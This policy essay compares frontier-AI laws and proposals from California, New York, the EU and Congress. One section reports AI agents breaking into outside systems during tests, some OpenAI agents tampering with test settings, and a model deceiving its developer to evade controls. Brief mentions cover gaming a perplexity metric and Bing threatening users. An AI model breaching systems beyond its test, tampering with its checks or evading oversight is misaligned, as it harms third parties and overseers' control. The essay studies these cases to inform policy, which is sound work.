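At the end of November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the limits would rise as confidence in safety grew and people's abilities improved. Before exceeding each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be or what would count as passing the check. But shared rules would address the problem behind the marginal-risk clause, because no company would fall behind its competitors by being the only careful one.

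As one yardstick, to use alongside other tests, OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the n words that actually come next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and it tends to fall predictably as developers use more data and computing power, so they can roughly estimate a model's perplexity before training it.

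However, perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. In *reinforcement learning*, developers reward a model for completing tasks, so it can become much better at writing software or breaking into computers without getting better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity could therefore lead developers to do more of this kind of training.

The measure would also be easy to game. If a model reserved a fifth of its probability for nonsense words, every real word's probability would fall by a fifth. A perplexity of 4 would rise to 5, and the model would look less capable without having lost any knowledge. Inspectors could catch this trick only if developers gave them close access to the model. Anthropic plans to finish its own proposal, a policy framework on the pace of AI development, by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan.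 15, 2027* (2026).

Even if nobody manipulated it, a perplexity score would only be a proxy for risk. A model behind strict filters and an identical copy that anyone can download have the same perplexity, but the copy is far more dangerous. The score also can't distinguish knowledge that helps someone design a vaccine from knowledge that helps someone design a virus. Developers could use a perplexity limit to decide when to stop and demonstrate their safeguards, much as an agency uses a screening threshold to decide when to begin a full review. But somebody would still have to set an acceptable level of residual risk to decide whether developers may continue.

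## Laws on frontier AI: which developers and which risks the rules cover

Legislators could set a limit on residual risk, which AI developers have avoided stating themselves. So far, their laws mostly require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to meet a particular safety standard, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

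### Four laws compared

| Law | Models and developers covered | Harm covered | Wording on how much safety is enough | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100m | Mass casualties, or $500m in damage | "Reasonable care" to prevent "unreasonable risks" | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% |
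| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500m | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn in property damage, from one incident | None; developers must follow their own frameworks | $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | None; developers must follow their own frameworks | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
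| EU AI Act (fines possible since August 2026) | Models presumed covered above 10²⁵ operations; the European Commission can add others | "Systemic risk", with no figure | "Assess and mitigate" the risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would also have required a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down, and yearly outside audits. After the governor vetoed the bill, a state working group recommended lighter rules. SB 53 followed. Anthropic supported it and some industry groups opposed it, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

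SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, in March 2026. The new law copies most of California's. Its main addition is a shorter deadline for developers to report critical safety incidents, 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. Unlike California's law, it also gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

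The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

### Computing power as a screening threshold

All four laws use the amount of computation in training to decide which models to cover. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, used about 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, although the model came close to the best American models of its day.

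Computing power is a rough guide to danger. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill would have covered. The EU partly solves this problem by letting the Commission add models below the computing threshold. In California, a state department must instead recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

How much a poor threshold matters depends on what the rules require of the developers it covers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an essay from February 2025, distinguishes rules that restrict what a company may do from *process* rules, which only require it to document and report. If a process rule covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer has some extra paperwork. That is a good reason to set a low threshold for reporting, but not for blocking a release.

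Another weakness of the cost threshold in SB 1047 was that cheaper computing could take a model outside the law without making it any safer. A training run that costs $100 million today might cost $50 million in a few years. The original RAISE Act had the same $100 million test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the final version dropped it.

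The revenue threshold spares small companies, but revenue has little to do with risk. Investors valued the start-up Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product to sell. If such a company trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, it would have to report serious incidents and publish a few basic facts when it released the model, but it wouldn't need a safety framework. It also couldn't be fined for ignoring those duties, because the fines in both states apply only to large developers.

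### Which harms count

Both state laws count only harm from a single incident. If a model helped criminals carry out 1,000 separate attacks that each did $5 million of damage, the total would be $5 billion, but no attack would reach the $1 billion threshold. The single-incident rule keeps the laws focused on catastrophes, though ordinary crime may do more harm in total.

The laws also exclude risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form, which is a version of the marginal-risk test. But the information has to come from "a source other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose AI model), so a developer can't excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that a rival's model gives them too. This is stricter than the marginal-risk clauses in the developers' own policies.

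### What "reasonable care" would have required

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in American negligence law. Judge Learned Hand, who also decided the case of the tugs without radios, put it as a formula in 1947. A person is negligent for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. A careful developer would therefore adopt a $5 million safeguard that prevents an expected loss of $10 million, but could leave out one that prevents only $1 million. This is the marginal test that regulators apply to chemicals, except that a jury often applies it after the accident.

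SB 1047 also used the phrase "unreasonable risk", a standard that applies to the risk remaining after safeguards. A developer might adopt every safeguard worth its cost and still have a model too dangerous to release. The bill would have forbidden that release, which a requirement of reasonable care alone might not do. Neither "reasonable care" nor "unreasonable risk" gives a number, so developers would have had to guess how a court would apply them, and a cautious developer might have taken precautions well beyond what was worthwhile.

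SB 53 lets each company decide how safe its models must be. The EU's code of practice requires developers to state their criteria for accepting risk, but lets them choose what level of risk to accept. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but the 2026 replacement removed that ban.

Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks can discourage them from promising much. A developer that promises to stop 99% of attacks on its filters can be caught if it stops only 97%, but it is much harder to show that a developer has broken a promise of "appropriate safeguards". Publishing the frameworks works against this, because customers and journalists can see which developers have promised less. A developer that weakens its framework must also publish a justification within 30 days.

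The fines are small. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing for a model could have faced a first fine of $100 million, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Legislators also dropped outside audits from the final versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required an audit every year from 2030, according to the California State Assembly. The original RAISE Act would also have required one every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Dropping the audits looks like a mistake, because the largest developers already published frameworks voluntarily. Requiring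 them to publish adds little, while an auditor could check whether they follow what they published.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during a security test. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents took part. Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which its models entered outside systems during tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

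These incidents happened inside the companies' testing programmes, while much of California's SB 53 applies only once a model is released. A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model it hasn't deployed. The law does require a developer's framework to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. But the framework only has to address catastrophic risk, so a developer could comply without planning for a break-in that does $10 million of damage.

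The duty to report incidents is narrower still. Of the four kinds of incident California's law defines, two require a death or injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, so it probably had no duty to report them under this law. OpenAI's case is less clear, because the company says some agents also tampered with its test settings.

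SB 1047 would probably have covered more of these incidents, because its definition of an incident included serious failures of a developer's controls even if nobody was hurt. But its ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk made an exception for "reasonable evaluation", so the bill also did not account for tests that could themselves be dangerous.

British railways count every train that passes a red signal, whether or not it hits anything. California could similarly require a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission. This would cost very little, because the developer has to investigate anyway, and the state would get information that companies now provide only voluntarily.

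Other laws may apply to these cases. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit can compensate victims and deter carelessness, but it comes after the damage has happened.

### Whether the EU Act covers tests inside companies

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue the EU Act's research exemption covers these tests. The Act excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer puts it on the market. On a plain reading, this includes security tests of an unreleased model.

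The opposing argument starts from the duty to reduce systemic risk, which covers risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. That word would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The exclusion also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The developers meant these tests to stay inside a simulation, so the exception may not apply even if a test breaks into a real company.

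Whether the exclusion applies probably depends on whether the developer had already put the model on the European market. If it had, the exclusion can't apply, because it covers only what happens before that point. The lawyers have a better case for a model that nobody outside the company has used, and the Act may then be weakest where the developer knows least about what the model can do. The Commission may soon have to take a position. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

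The exemption exists because research that stays in a laboratory harms nobody outside it. That reason no longer applies once a test reaches other people's computers, so legislators could end the exemption at that point without burdening ordinary research.

### Released models or internal tests

The best use of the next dollar of safety spending depends on how much harm earlier measures have left. Suppose misuse of released models would do $1 billion of damage a year without filters, and the filters stop 95% of it. A better filter that halves the remaining damage saves $25 million a year, less the cost of its false refusals. If break-ins during tests do $50 million of damage a year, and checking the test networks would prevent 80% of it, the check saves $40 million, more than the better filter. But if the filters stop only 80% of misuse damage, halving the rest saves $100 million, and the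 better filter should come first.

Nobody has published reliable figures for either kind of damage. Still, the 2026 cases suggest that internal testing is easier to improve than the filters on released models. Anthropic's models got out through a configuration error, which an independent check before the test might have found. Developers have already worked on filters for years, and making them stricter blocks more harmless requests. Further effort to prevent cyberattacks by the AI systems themselves is therefore probably worth more inside the companies.

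The risk from biological weapons is different, because a terrorist needs access to a model, and access is much easier to get once the model is released. It would also be a mistake to shift all the effort because of a few conspicuous break-ins, none of which is known to have killed anyone.

### What the laws cost and what they achieve

The best-known cost estimates for the EU Act don't concern frontier models. In 2021 Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The draft at the time mainly covered high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and had no rules for general-purpose models. Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, from a team that worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that Mueller had misused the study's figures. Its estimate that compliance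 would raise the cost of an AI system by up to 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that weren't already meeting any of the Act's requirements.

The effect of SB 53 also depends on what companies already do. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already committed publicly to some of the most burdensome measures, such as risk assessments. Making such measures a legal duty therefore adds little cost. It also adds little benefit, unless the law reaches a less careful company or stops a careful one from abandoning its promises.

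There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of the harm that any of the four laws would prevent, but a rough calculation can show how much a law would have to prevent to justify its cost. Suppose ten developers each spend $20 million a year to comply, or $200 million in total. If the value of a statistical life is $13 million, the law has to prevent about 15 expected deaths a year. If the main danger is an attack that kills 10,000 people, the law has to lower the yearly chance of one by about 0.15 percentage points, or 1 in 650.

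Delay could cost far more than paperwork. If a new model is worth $6 billion a year more to its users than the one it replaces, holding it back for a month costs them $500 million. A law that added this cost would have to lower the chance of an attack by about 1 in 190 to be worthwhile. SB 53 avoids the cost because it doesn't make developers wait for permission to release a model.

### Federal bills and the attempt to override state laws

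The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws but has not yet replaced them. An executive order from December 2025 directs agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court or Congress to block one.

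Several proposals in Congress would create a national standard:

- In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft proposed to override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
- In July two of the draft's authors joined others in introducing the FRONTIER Act. It would set duties by the size of the developer and bring back independent audits, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains.
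- In September senators were drafting a stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would create a duty of care, let the government block the release of an unsafe model, and override state laws. The company could challenge the decision in federal court.

Congress had not passed any of these by early December 2026. A single national standard would save developers from having to meet many slightly different ones, but the saving is still small because there are only two state laws and they are similar. Overriding the state laws before a federal law is ready would give up their modest benefits for little gain.

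Giving a regulator the power to block a release would turn the rules into what Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call *approval regulation*. The regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. This works fairly well for drugs because a drug is a clearly defined product, regulators know most of the ways it can go wrong, and a company can't easily hide a clinical trial. Frontier AI fits these conditions badly because a developer can change a model after approval, nobody has a full list of the dangers, and much of the riskiest work happens out of sight.

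Carpenter and Ezell also point out that most of the cost of approval comes from the tests that precede the decision. So the Senate's dispute over who runs the tests may affect the law's cost more than the dispute over who can block a model.

### How federal cost-benefit review would treat an AI rule

State laws and acts of Congress don't have to pass a federal cost-benefit test. But if Congress told an agency to write detailed rules for frontier AI, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, would normally review them. For a major rule, usually one that affects the economy by at least $100 million a year, the agency has to estimate the costs and benefits and compare the rule with alternatives.

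The costs of an AI rule would be fairly easy to estimate, but the benefits would depend on the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the agency left the benefits blank, the rule would look like a pure loss, as air-pollution rules now can at the EPA. A break-even analysis like the one above, which the 2003 federal guidance also allows, is better, but it can't show whether lowering the risk by 1 in 650 is realistic.

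OIRA's review rarely stops a rule. Susan Dudley, a former head of the office, found that agencies withdrew about 6% of rules during review, and many of those had other problems. Courts can also strike down a rule whose analysis is "arbitrary and capricious", but they usually accept a disputed estimate if the agency gives a sensible reason for it.

The January 2025 executive order on deregulation is a more serious obstacle. It requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new rule's costs. These requirements don't account for benefits, so they could stop an AI rule that was clearly worthwhile. The order exempts rules on national security, and the government might use that exemption for AI.

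OIRA reviews general rules, not individual decisions, so it probably would not review an order to block one model. Such an order would be the most expensive use of the Senate bill's powers, but it might get the least economic analysis unless Congress required more.

### Whether small measures help

Supporters of modest rules think such rules cost little and prepare governments to do more, because a state that has never received a safety report has no staff who know how to read one. Reporting duties and whistleblower protections can also reveal dangers in time for stronger rules.

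Some people who want much stronger regulation are less enthusiastic, because they worry that campaigning for weak laws takes time from campaigning for stronger ones, and that legislators who have passed one AI law will feel they have dealt with the problem. Psychologists have studied whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. A 1983 review by Beaman and colleagues found mixed results, some in the opposite direction. In California, the small measure came after the large one had failed, so it didn't displace anything.

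The opposite worry is that limited rules will expand. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues that governments have strong incentives to protect well-organised groups and compete militarily, but weak incentives to reduce catastrophic risk, because most of the harm would fall on foreigners or people who can't yet vote. He expects regulation to hold back civilian AI while military AI advances quickly, as he thinks happened with nuclear technology.

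His main example is the environmental movement of the 1970s, which won nearly everything it asked for, including the National Environmental Policy Act. The Act now slows down the solar and wind farms that would reduce emissions. He argues that if such a successful campaign could backfire so badly, AI safety campaigners shouldn't expect to do better, especially since many of them want permits for AI models.

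A commenter on the essay, tlevin, replied that one failure doesn't show what to expect from AI policy, and that the comparison should also include successes such as the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals. This is a strong reply. The EPA estimated in 2011 that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act would prevent about 230,000 early deaths in 2020, with benefits of around $2 trillion against costs of $65 billion. The agency was judging its own programme, but even a tenth of those benefits would exceed the costs.

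Another commenter, David Mathers, doubted that regulating companies has much to do with whether governments build military AI. If commercial research drives the technology, slowing that research would also slow military AI. Tabarrok replied to the critics that even well-designed proposals spread fear of AI, which other people then use to justify bad proposals.

Environmental review grew largely because opponents could ask a judge to cancel a project's approval over a missing study. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to get approval, so there is none to cancel, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the fines. New York's law is similar, although its regulator could add requirements over time. Regulation usually gets stricter over time, but so far the reverse has happened with AI, since each state ended up with a weaker law than the one its legislature first passed.

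The Senate's draft carries a greater risk of delay. If outsiders could sue the government for failing to block a model, officials would have the same reason as environmental agencies to demand another study before every release. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting who can sue and setting a deadline for the government's decision.

Opponents of early regulation often ask for evidence of harm first. Newsom wrote in his SB 1047 veto that AI rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to share it. Legislators who wait for proof before they require disclosure may therefore never get it. Lawyers advise companies not to write dangers down, because the documents can lose them a lawsuit. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company never published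 a report on what had gone wrong.

The essay accepts that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone rules that restrict what companies may do. The researchers it criticises, led by Rishi Bommasani, asked for strong evidence mainly before "highly committal" policies, so the two sides disagree less than the debate suggests. A duty to report break-ins commits a government to very little, and the reports would help it judge whether a power to block models, which is a much larger commitment, is worth having.
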